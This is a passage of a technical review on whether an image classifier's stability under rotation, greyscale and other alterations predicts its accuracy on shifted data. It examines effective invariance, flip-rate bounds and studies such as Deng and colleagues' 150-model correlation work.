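# Does a vision model's stability under input changes predict how well it works in the real world?

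## The claim and the terms it uses

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "teapot". Its developers train it on labelled pictures and measure how often it is right on other pictures from the same source. They then use it on unlabelled pictures, from cameras and places that may differ a good deal from those in the training set, and its accuracy often falls. One easy way to estimate how accurate it will be in use is to turn, blur or dim some pictures slightly and count how often its answer changes. The inference is that a model whose answers rarely change will stay accurate on the varied pictures it is given in use.

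The idea has long seemed intuitive. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, wrote that a classifier less sensitive to small changes "should generalize better", meaning that it should be right more often on data it has not seen. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, reach a mostly sceptical conclusion but accept that people trust an answer more if it survives every small change to the picture, such as a two-degree rotation. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, began from the converse, that a model which generalises well should be invariant to certain visual factors. The converse is easier to believe, and it may well be true even if stable models do not generalise well.

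Engineers also rely on the inference in practice. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (*RoboChallenge*, 2025) run a service that tests robot-control models on real robot arms, where lighting and camera positions drift from day to day. To argue that the drift does little harm, they altered the images in one input from a typical run by hand. The model's output stayed steady, which they took as confirmation that background changes do not alter the test results much. But the best of the five models they had tested completed only 42.67% of its trials, so an output on that benchmark can easily be steady and still wrong.

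Stability checks are appealing largely because they need no labels and no field trial. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who studied wildlife camera images in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, note that sorting and labelling images by hand severely limits how much data biologists can use. Ng and colleagues point out that practitioners often have only a black-box model and unlabelled data from an unknown source. A stability check works under those conditions because it needs only the model's answers on the original pictures and on altered copies, which takes one extra run per copy.

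### Stability, accuracy and shift

A classifier $f$ gives every class a probability. Its prediction $f(x)$ for a picture $x$ is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on held-out pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nearly all evaluation in machine learning relies on the assumption that a model with low test error will do similarly well on future examples from the same distribution.

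A model is invariant to a change in its input when its output stays the same under that change. The flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted class changes, and consistency is one minus the flip rate. Terms vary between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call the share of changed predictions the "flip probability" and use "Flip Rate" for that share divided by the share for AlexNet, an early neural network. The flip rate does not measure confidence, which can fall substantially before the class changes. Deng and colleagues therefore built a score, effective invariance, that uses both the predicted class and the confidence.

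Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined two quantities that are easy to confuse. Corruption robustness is the probability that $f(c(x)) = y$, where $c$ is an alteration and $y$ is the true label. Perturbation robustness is the probability that $f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small alteration. Only perturbation robustness can be measured without labels, because it compares the model's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original input. Kalita and Singh make the same distinction when they describe accuracy as agreement with the true label and consistency as the model's agreement with itself.

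A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) divide shifts by their origin. Synthetic shifts come from altering existing images, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Natural shifts occur in unaltered images collected at a different time, place or in a different way. A corruption is a standard alteration of set strength, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur or JPEG compression.

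Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose standard validation set holds 50,000 images. Six other test sets keep its classes, or some of them, and change the pictures:

- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each to the validation images. It is the only synthetic shift of the six.
- ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs, 10,000 to a set, that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating the original collection procedure.
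- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, holds 50,000 photographs that crowd workers took in their own homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unaltered images from 200 classes, selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, video-game images and other renditions of 200 classes.
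- ImageNet-Sketch holds 50,000 sketch-like images in all 1,000 classes.

The figures for the last three come from Deng and colleagues. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) counts ImageNet-V2 as in-distribution data, while Deng and colleagues and Taori and colleagues treat it as a shift. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, which favours calling it a shift. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points, partly because of clutter. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, found that models did some 20 to 30 points better on isolated objects, but a gap of at least 15 points remained.

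Studies that compare many models usually report a correlation between stability and accuracy. Pearson's coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's coefficient $\rho$ is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on whether the more stable model is also the more accurate one. A partial correlation removes what a third quantity explains linearly. For stability $s$, accuracy in deployment $q$ and in-distribution accuracy $a$ it is

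$$r_{sq\cdot a} = \frac{r_{sq} - r_{sa}\,r_{qa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sa}^2)(1-r_{qa}^2)}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stability correlates at 0.90 with deployment accuracy and at 0.93 with in-distribution accuracy, and that the two accuracies correlate at 0.97. The partial correlation between stability and deployment accuracy, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, is then about −0.02, so stability adds almost nothing to a linear prediction based on in-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues call in-distribution accuracy a confounder for this reason and measure effective robustness, which is the accuracy under shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts. Kalita and Singh similarly require any stability score to predict robustness better than clean accuracy does.

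### What a low flip rate guarantees

A low flip rate limits how much accuracy a model can lose when its inputs change. Suppose a model classifies 8,000 of 10,000 labelled pictures correctly, and blurring them all flips 500 of its predictions but changes none of the true labels. In the worst case, all 500 of those predictions were correct before the blur, which leaves 7,500 correct. A model with 80% accuracy and a 5% flip rate is therefore at least 75% accurate on the blurred pictures.

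The general argument is just as short. Write $T$ for the alteration, $a$ for clean accuracy and $d$ for the flip rate. If the model was right on $x$ and its prediction did not flip, it is right on $T(x)$ too, because the label is the same. The pictures that fail this description are those it had wrong, a share $1-a$, and those that flipped, a share $d$. Hence

$$P\big(f(T(x)) = y\big) \;\ge\; a - d.$$

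Altered accuracy also has an upper limit. If the model gets an altered picture right, either it got the original right or its prediction flipped, so altered accuracy is at most $a + d$, or 85% in the example. When the flip rate is zero, the two limits are equal and altered accuracy equals clean accuracy, whether that is 95% or 5%. Stability therefore limits how much accuracy can change when pictures are altered, but doesn't determine how accurate the model is to begin with.

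The guarantee also requires $a$ as well as the flip rate $d$, and measuring $a$ takes labels. The developer's own test set already has them. On unlabelled pictures from the field, an engineer can measure $d$ to any precision but can't calculate $a - d$, because $a$ is unknown.

### From altered pictures to deployment

The bound so far concerns pictures that the experimenter altered. Deployment brings other pictures, with a distribution $Q$ of their own. To get from one to the other we need a measure of how far apart they are, and the one that fits the argument is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event $A$:

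$$\mathrm{TV}(P_T, Q) = \sup_A \,|P_T(A) - Q(A)|,$$

where $P_T$ is the distribution of altered pictures together with their labels. "The classifier is right" is one such event. Its probability under $Q$ can therefore fall short of its probability under $P_T$ by at most the total variation distance, and

$$\text{accuracy on } Q \;\ge\; a - d - \mathrm{TV}(P_T, Q).$$

If the distance were 0.10, the model in the example would be guaranteed at least 65% in deployment. Once the distance reaches 0.75, the bound is zero and rules out nothing.

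The total variation distance between distributions of photographs is usually close to its maximum of 1. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) gives an equivalent definition that makes this easier to see. If we pair draws from the two distributions so that as many pairs as possible match exactly, the distance is the share of pairs whose members differ. Pairs that differ only slightly still count as different. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes, two distributions that each sit on a single point are at distance 1 whenever the points differ, however close they are.

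*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) extends this to an example more like images. It takes points spread evenly along a vertical line segment in the plane and shifts the segment sideways by a distance $\theta$. For any nonzero $\theta$, however small, the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions is 1. Images plausibly behave in the same way. The pixel grids that look like photographs form a thin set within all possible grids, and changing the sensor or compression setting, or adding simulated fog, shifts that set. Even where two such sets cross, their overlap normally has probability zero.

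The rate at which a program can correctly tell which of two collections a picture comes from gives a rough lower bound on the distance between them. Researchers now widely use this test, called dataset classification; *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists uses from licence plates to brain scans. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that neural networks sorted pictures from three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, with 84.7% accuracy on held-out images. For three equally common sources, a success rate $s$ implies an average pairwise distance of at least $(3s-1)/2$, which here is about 0.77. That is enough to reduce the 75% in the example to zero, and the true distance may be larger, even though the makers of these collections wanted broad coverage of ordinary photographs.

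An empty bound does not mean the classifier will fail. Total variation is the largest difference in probability between the two distributions over all events, but the probability that the classifier is right may be much the same under both. Using the earth mover's distance does not solve the problem by itself. That distance between the two line segments is just $\theta$, but a classifier's answer jumps at the boundary between two classes, so a small change in pixels can still cause a large change in accuracy unless one assumes more about the model. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether flip rates predict accuracy in deployment.

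### Two stable classifiers that fail

The simplest stable classifier gives the same answer to every picture. Its flip rate is zero under any alteration, but with 1,000 equally common classes it is right only 0.1% of the time. Measuring confidence as well does not reveal this problem, because the classifier can assign a probability of 1 to its answer every time. The bound still holds, but it guarantees only 0.1% accuracy on altered pictures, which is the accuracy on unaltered pictures minus the flip rate of zero.

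Nobody would deploy that classifier, but the second example is more worrying because it would pass an ordinary test. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Blurring or rotating a picture leaves the grass green, so the flip rate stays near zero. In-distribution accuracy is also high, but the network fails on a cow on a beach.

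Suppose cows and camels are equally common and 90% of the animals in the test set stand on their usual ground. A model that takes the shortcut of judging by the ground scores 90%, and blurring changes none of its predictions, so the guarantee of 90% accuracy on blurred test pictures holds. Now suppose the model is deployed where only 20% of the animals stand on their usual ground, and the pictures have the same blur, so that nothing else differs. The total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the bound guarantees only 90% − 0 − 70% = 20%, which is also the model's actual accuracy. Blurring and rotating the test pictures would not have revealed this problem. Removing the colour or pasting the animals onto other backgrounds might have, but the experimenter would have had to suspect the background first.

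Beery and colleagues report that a commercial image-labelling service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels, all at 0.97 or above, included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on wildlife-camera pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it at those sites and at nine new ones in the same region with the same animals. The error rate was 20.83% at the familiar sites and 41.08% at the new ones, although the training had included random crops, mirror images and colour distortion. Background probably does not explain the whole gap, since cropping the pictures down to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, and the rate at the new sites was then more than double the rate at the familiar ones. The result shows that training on altered copies does not necessarily prepare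 a model for a new place, but it does not prove that the classifier was stable, because Beery and colleagues did not count flips.

The flip rate measures only $d$, so inferring performance from stability requires three premises, each of which affects the bound. First, the alteration must keep the true label. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a model that still answers "6" is stable but wrong. If a share $\lambda$ of the labels changes, the bound drops by a further $\lambda$. Second, the alteration must resemble the change that the model will meet, or the distance to $Q$ will make the bound too weak to guarantee anything. Third, the original prediction must have been right, which is the term $a$. Kalita and Singh found that models for a retinal-imaging task failed in this third way, making many wrong predictions that did not change under six mild alterations.

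### Stable outputs and stable relations

The word "invariance" has a second meaning in this literature, and it concerns something else. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a training method, as a cure for the cow-on-grass problem. The method takes labelled data from several environments, such as different countries or cameras, and looks for features of the picture whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the features. For the usual loss functions the condition is that

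$$E[\,Y \mid \Phi(X) = h\,]$$

has the same value in every environment, for every feature value $h$ that occurs in all of them. In words, if the features look like this, the chance of a cow is the same everywhere.

Grass fails the condition. Suppose that 80% of cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, that the same percentages of camels stand on sand, and that each country has equal numbers of both animals. A green background then means a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. The relation between feature and label differs between the countries, but the network's output on any given picture is equally stable under blur in both. Conversely, a classifier that uses the animal's outline may relate to the label identically on pastures and beaches, but still change its answer when heavy blur hides the outline.

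In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives a slope of 1 in every environment. Predicting it from $X_2$ gives a slope of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$. This slope is 0.95 when $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.98 when it is 20, so it looks almost as stable as the slope for $X_1$. But it falls to 0.17 when $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, and a rule that uses $X_2$ and was fitted in the first two environments predicts $Y$ badly there.

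The stable relation is much closer to what someone deploying a model wants, but checking it takes labels from several environments, while flip rates need no labels. It also does not ensure accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that a predictor which uses no features is invariant and nearly useless, and Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, make the same point about a model that guesses at random. The right features are also hard to find. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that a common linear form of the method can miss the truly invariant predictor even with infinitely many training environments, and can perform worse in new environments than ordinary training.

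An unstable clue is sometimes worth keeping. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, attribute some of the disappointing results of invariant predictors to causes missing from the data. Other measurements can substitute for a missing cause as long as the link between the two holds. If a cow is tiny in the image, the grass may be the best evidence that it is a cow, provided that cows and grass still tend to appear together where the picture was taken.

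## 150 image classifiers tested on rotated and greyscale images

The strongest experimental evidence that stability predicts real-world performance is a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues. They turned test images on their side or removed their colour, then measured how consistent the answers of 150 classifiers remained. Models with steadier answers were also more accurate, both on ordinary photographs and on paintings, sketches and blurred images. For rotation, the linear correlation between steadiness and accuracy was at least 0.90 on all eight test sets. Deng and colleagues first posted the study in July 2022, so the findings may not apply to models released since.

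### Effective invariance

Deng and colleagues measured stability with a score they call effective invariance, or EI. Write $\hat y$ and $\hat p$ for the predicted class and the confidence on the original picture, and $\hat y_t$ and $\hat p_t$ for the same two things on the altered copy. For one picture,

$$\mathrm{EI} = \mathbf{1}[\hat y = \hat y_t]\,\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the two predicted classes agree and 0 if they differ.

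Suppose a model labels a picture "teapot" with confidence 0.9 and labels the rotated copy "teapot" with confidence 0.7. The EI is √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.79. If the model had labeled the rotated copy "vase", the EI would be zero, whatever its confidence. A model's score on a test set is its average EI over all the pictures.

That average is the product of two quantities. If $d$ is the flip rate and $g$ is the average of $\sqrt{\hat p_t \hat p}$ over the pictures that did not flip, then

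$$\overline{\mathrm{EI}} = (1-d)\,g.$$

A model that keeps 75% of its predictions with $g = 0.8$ has an average EI of 0.6, and so does one that keeps all of them with $g = 0.6$. A low EI may therefore mean that the model often changes its predictions, or only that it has low confidence. A high EI rules out a high flip rate, because $g$ cannot exceed 1 and so $d$ is at most $1 - \overline{\mathrm{EI}}$.

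The obvious alternative is to measure how far apart the two full lists of class probabilities are. Researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence for this. It compares each list, $p$ and $q$, with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The measure is zero when the lists are identical, so a low value is supposed to mean a stable model. Deng and colleagues rejected it because it ignores which class the model ranks first and how confident the model is in that class.

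An invented example with four classes shows the problem. The teapot model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other three classes, and its divergence is about 0.032. A second, nearly undecided model gives one class a probability of 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. After the rotation, a different class has the 0.28. The second model's prediction has changed, but its divergence is only about 0.0015, which makes it look about twenty times as stable as the teapot model. EI is 0.79 for the teapot model and 0 for the second model.

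The paper illustrates the point with similar cases, including a flipped prediction with a divergence of 0.029 and a confident, unflipped one with a divergence of 0.076. The EI values printed for two of these cases, 0.630 and 0.112, seem to be missing the square root. With four classes, the highest probability is at least 0.25, so a geometric mean of 0.112 is impossible.

### Models, test sets and alterations

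The 150 models came from TIMM, a public library of trained networks. Of these, 100 were trained only on the ImageNet training set, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. The architectures ranged from VGG, an early deep network, to vision transformers, a newer type.

The eight test sets were the ImageNet validation set, three versions of ImageNet-V2 that differ in how Recht and colleagues sampled the pictures, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Blur. ImageNet-Blur, which consists of validation images under the strongest Gaussian blur, is the only synthetic shift. *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance* adds ObjectNet.

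Deng and colleagues rotated each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and averaged the three scores. They chose right angles because rotating by any other angle requires interpolating between pixels, which leaves artefacts. For the greyscale test, they removed the colour and kept the brightness.

The study computed EI separately on each test set, using the same pictures on which it measured accuracy, so an engineer who wanted to use the score the same way would need unlabelled pictures from where the model will be used. Checking stability on the developer's own test pictures is easier, but the study did not examine whether that predicts accuracy elsewhere.

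Pearson's $r$ is calculated here using the logit of each accuracy $a$, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. This gives more weight to differences near either end of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. The change doesn't affect Spearman's $\rho$.

### The correlations

They repeated the test on 90 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new pictures gathered in a similar way, and CINIC-10 contains 90,000 pictures taken from ImageNet.

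| Test set | Rotation, $r$ | Rotation, $\rho$ | Greyscale, $r$ | Greyscale, $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-V2, version A | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet-V2, version B | 0.921 | 0.926 | 0.865 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-V2, version C | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.888 | 0.856 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.928 | 0.846 | 0.940 | 0.900 |
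| ImageNet-A | 0.910 | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.703 |
| ObjectNet | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.936 | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.899 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.917 | 0.905 | 0.835 | 0.860 |

On ImageNet-Blur, $r$ was 0.902 and 0.914 for the two alterations, and $\rho$ was 0.875 and 0.858. For rotation on ImageNet-R, the rank correlation was 0.846. If EI and accuracy are roughly normally distributed, this means that the model with the higher EI will be the more accurate in about 83% of randomly chosen pairs.

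The paper gives two different lower limits for the rotation results. According to the main figure's caption, $\rho$ is above 0.875, but according to the text, both coefficients are above 0.840. The figure's ImageNet-R panel shows 0.846, so only the limit in the text is correct for that figure. ImageNet-A, which appears in another figure, has a value of 0.778, below both limits.

On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Blur, 83 of the models scored below 20%. Deng and colleagues observe that most models trained only on ImageNet are scattered at the low end, while the models trained on more data lie apart from them and form a line. This weakens the result, because if one group of models is both steadier and more accurate than another, the gap between the groups can produce a high $r$ even when EI ranks the models within each group badly. The lower rank correlations on ImageNet-A fit this explanation.

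Rotating the pictures by more angles raised the rank correlation slightly. With the largest set of angles tested, it rose from 0.846 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and from 0.778 to 0.814 on ImageNet-A.

### Augmented training against more training data

In one part of the study, Deng and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and compared 14 ResNet-50 models trained with strong data augmentation to three trained on more real pictures. Of the 14, three used automatic policies for choosing how to alter the pictures, six used methods such as AugMix, CutMix and PixMix, and five used adversarial training, which adds small changes computed to mislead the network.

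The augmented models followed the general line between EI and accuracy on the validation set and ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A. The three models with more data followed it on all three test sets. Deng and colleagues conclude that more data seems to improve invariance and accuracy more effectively than augmentation, which they call an initial observation.

This comparison is fairly weak because it includes only three models and uses ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Another ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs is probably at a disadvantage there for reasons unrelated to rotation. Training on extra photographs may remove that disadvantage, but altered copies of the originals may not. Still, the general trend line would have given wrong estimates of the 14 augmented models' accuracy on ImageNet-A.

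### Consistency and confidence taken separately

Since EI combines the flip rate with confidence, either one might account for the correlation. The supplement reports how plain consistency, one minus the flip rate, did under rotation. These are the rank correlations with accuracy:

| Test set | Consistency alone | EI | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.973 | 0.927 | −0.905 |
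| ImageNet-R | 0.870 | 0.846 | −0.172 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.765 | 0.778 | −0.257 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.801 | 0.897 | 0.148 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.848 | 0.934 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.787 | 0.927 | 0.270 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.637 | 0.905 | 0.334 |

The divergence between a model's predictions for the original and altered images falls as stability rises, so a useful divergence measure would have a correlation with accuracy close to −1. The correlation is that strong only on the validation set. Deng and colleagues explain that models tend to spread their probability across many classes when images are hard, and two such predictions are similar even if their top classes differ.

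The exact ImageNet figures for the divergence may be wrong. The supplement also measures stability by the change in accuracy after rotation, and several of the resulting correlations match those of the divergence almost to the third decimal, such as $r = -0.862$ against $-0.861$ on the validation set. Two such different measures are unlikely to agree so closely, so one set may be mislabelled. The divergence also did badly on CIFAR-10, where the figures do not have this problem.

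Plain consistency did better than EI on the validation set. On ImageNet-R, consistency did better by rank correlation, but EI did better by Pearson's $r$ (0.928 against 0.882). By rank, adding confidence made the largest difference on CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1 and, among the ImageNet sets, helped most on ImageNet-Sketch. A good part of the correlation therefore remains without confidence, but on some shifts consistency alone is a much weaker predictor than one would expect from the headline numbers.

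Measuring a model's confidence doesn't require altered images. In the first version of their paper, Deng and colleagues reported that average confidence did not correlate strongly with accuracy. *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares confidence with EI across 140 ImageNet models from the same library. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.625 for confidence and 0.814 for EI on ImageNet-R, and 0.777 and 0.949 on ObjectNet. EI had the higher correlation on all six of the paper's ImageNet test sets. This is good evidence that stability adds something to raw confidence when comparing many different ImageNet models.

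For CIFAR-10 models, it was less clear whether EI or confidence did better. Confidence had a higher Pearson correlation than EI on both shifted test sets that Liu and colleagues tried (0.982 against 0.886 on CIFAR-10.1, and 0.978 against 0.913 on CINIC-10), but EI had the higher rank correlation on CINIC-10.

### Stable models or simply better ones

Deng and colleagues did not control for in-distribution accuracy. More accurate models may also be more stable under rotation, in which case EI would only identify the models that the developer's labelled test set already identifies. The published figures cannot settle this, because calculating a partial correlation would require the correlation between models' EI on a dataset such as ImageNet-R and their accuracy on the validation set, which the paper does not report.

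In *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) ranked 173 ImageNet models and 89 vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures, by accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. This ranking correlated with actual accuracy on ImageNet-V2 at 0.954, about as well as rotation EI did for the 150 models. EI therefore seems to add little on a test set so close to the original. But the correlation was only 0.619 on ObjectNet and 0.452 on ImageNet-R, partly because vision-language models follow different trends. A second predictor could be useful for such a mixed pool of models, although Tu and colleagues did not test EI.

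Resemblance between the input changes and the distribution shift probably doesn't explain the correlation. Few deployed cameras rotate their pictures by 90 degrees, and the test sets are not made up of sideways photographs. ObjectNet comes closest, because crowd workers placed the objects at random rotations, and rotation EI had its highest correlation there, 0.982. But greyscale EI also had its highest correlation on ObjectNet, and removing colour is unrelated to how an object is positioned.

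Deng and colleagues do suggest a link of this sort for ImageNet-R, where greyscale EI had a correlation of 0.940, against 0.868 on the validation set. Paintings and video-game images have unusual colours, so a model that can do without colour should cope better with them. This is plausible, but by the same reasoning greyscale EI should also be a strong predictor for sketches, which often have little colour, and its correlation on ImageNet-Sketch is 0.841, the lowest among the ImageNet sets.

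Another possibility is that stability under one alteration brings stability under others, so that a rotation test also indicates how a model will handle changes the experimenter never tried. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports some spillover. Training a model to be invariant to rotation and shear also made it more stable under mirror flips, though training on flips did not help with rotation. Training on hue changes helped with greyscale, and vice versa. But these alterations are closely related, and a mirror flip is much more like a rotation than a new country or a new camera is. General model quality seems to me the simpler explanation, and Deng and colleagues partly suggest it when they note that models trained on more data gained in both stability and accuracy.

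### One model on many test sets

Deng and colleagues also argue that a single classifier's EI on each of many test sets indicates its accuracy on that set, so an engineer could estimate accuracy without labels. They tested this on ImageNet-C with six networks. For each network, under both rotation and greyscale, $r$ was between 0.906 and 0.955 and $\rho$ between 0.933 and 0.980.

ImageNet-C makes this an easy test because all its sets contain the same photographs. Stronger corruption makes the pictures harder to recognise, so accuracy, confidence and stability all fall together, and almost any sign of difficulty would predict accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested two of the same networks on 95 test sets from ImageNet-C, and average confidence did better than EI for both. With EfficientNet-B2, $r$ was 0.987 for confidence and 0.932 for EI. With Inception-V4, it was 0.960 for confidence and 0.938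 for EI. Neither study shows that EI would predict a drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures from a new place.

### Wildlife cameras

The most informative later result concerns iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures whose test data differ from the training data in camera angle, lighting and background. It is much closer to deployment than sketches or blurred photographs are. In the supplement to the 2022 study, Deng and colleagues adapted 30 ImageNet classifiers to iWildCam and found that rotation EI correlated with performance at $r = 0.902$ and $\rho = 0.915$.

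Liu and colleagues tested EI on iWildCam with about 35 other models and found correlations of only 0.337 and 0.362. If we again assume normality, the steadier of two randomly chosen models would be the better one about 87% of the time in the earlier pool and 62% in the later one. Zheng co-wrote both papers, so a misunderstanding of the score is unlikely to explain the difference.

The gap between the two studies may well come from the choice of models. The earlier study's 30 classifiers covered nine architectures, from AlexNet, which was already ten years old, to much newer designs. Such models differ so much in quality that any sign of quality would rank them fairly well. The later study's models were all ResNet-50s and differed only in their training. Correlations tend to shrink when models are more alike, but confidence still reached $r = 0.635$ and $\rho = 0.445$ in the same pool, so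 the models were not too similar to tell apart. The later study also measured performance by accuracy, while the earlier one used macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. That could explain some of the gap.

Liu and colleagues tried to improve EI by averaging each picture's score with those of similar pictures that received the same label. This raised the rank correlation on ImageNet-R from 0.814 to 0.931. On iWildCam, the increase from 0.362 to 0.393 was not statistically significant. An engineer choosing between several training runs of one network faces much the same problem as Liu and colleagues did with the ResNet-50s, and on this evidence EI would help little.

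### New places and new hospitals

Deng and colleagues list several limits of their study. Some networks are built to be insensitive to rotation, so their rotation scores might be high whatever their accuracy, although a greyscale score might still predict how accurate they are. The study covers only whole-image classification, and none of its ImageNet test sets represents a geographic shift, in which the pictures come from other parts of the world.

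Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, tested a related score on such a shift. They do not alter pictures. They take two different photographs of the same class and measure how far apart the model's outputs are, then do the same for photographs of different classes. With $SV$ for the average squared distance within a class and $AV$ for the average between classes, the score is

$$\mathrm{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{SV}{AV}.$$

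For 27 ImageNet models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on Dollar Street, a set of 1,600 pictures that vary by region and household income, was 0.940. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlation was still 0.804 on Dollar Street, and it was 0.949 on ObjectNet and 0.700 on ImageNet-R. So a score based on output stability can add information beyond in-distribution accuracy. But this score needs labelled source pictures to form the pairs, and it measures how well a model separates its classes as much as how stable it is.

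In their work on chest X-rays, the matching pairs were two X-rays of the same patient, and the task was to predict how well a model would do at other hospitals. On X-rays from Vietnam, steadiness within pairs had a rank correlation of −0.19 with performance. The distance between X-rays of different patients alone had a correlation of 0.64, and the full ratio had one of 0.89. A model can be steady on the same patient because it responds weakly to everything, and dividing by $AV$ corrects for that.

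When the matching pairs were rotated copies, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.709 across four outside datasets, almost the same as the 0.715 for pairs from the same patient. Ordinary performance on labelled X-rays from the original source had a slightly higher correlation than either, at 0.727.

EI has no such correction. A classifier that gives every picture the same label with probability 1 has an EI of 1, the highest possible. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve label-free scores, all based on a model's outputs for unaltered pictures. EI is not among them. The most reliable was the nuclear norm, which is high when a model is confident and spreads its predictions over many classes. With 1,000 classes, the classifier that always gives the same label would have a nuclear norm of about 0.03 out of 1.

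## 204 ImageNet models tested on altered images and on new photographs

Deng and colleagues left open whether stability predicts anything that ordinary accuracy does not. Two years earlier, Taori and colleagues had studied a very similar question using 204 ImageNet models. They measured each model's accuracy on altered pictures and on unaltered pictures from new sources, then subtracted the accuracy expected from its ordinary test score. The remainder for new photographs in ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with the remainder for corruptions, and −0.05 with the remainder for adversarial attacks, the misleading changes used in adversarial training.

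These remainders come from labelled accuracy rather than flip rates, but accuracy can't fall by more than the flip rate. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the study was right on 76.13% of clean pictures and 41.59% of corrupted ones, so corruption must have changed at least 34.5% of its predictions on average. A model that kept nearly all its predictions would be far more accurate than its rivals on corrupted pictures. If that kind of stability carried over to new photographs, the study had a good chance of detecting it.

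### Effective and relative robustness

The paper gives an example of two models. The first has an accuracy of 0.80 on the standard test set and 0.75 on a shifted one, while the second falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5, and Taori and colleagues want a measure by which the first is more robust. The size of the drop is not enough by itself, because the expected drop depends on a model's accuracy on the standard test set.

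They therefore begin with standard models, meaning those trained on the usual ImageNet training set with no special measures for robustness. Each one is a point on a plot, with its standard accuracy on one axis and its shifted accuracy on the other. After a logit transformation of both axes the points lie close to a straight line. The fitted line gives a function $\beta(a)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose standard accuracy is $a$. Effective robustness is the vertical distance from that line:

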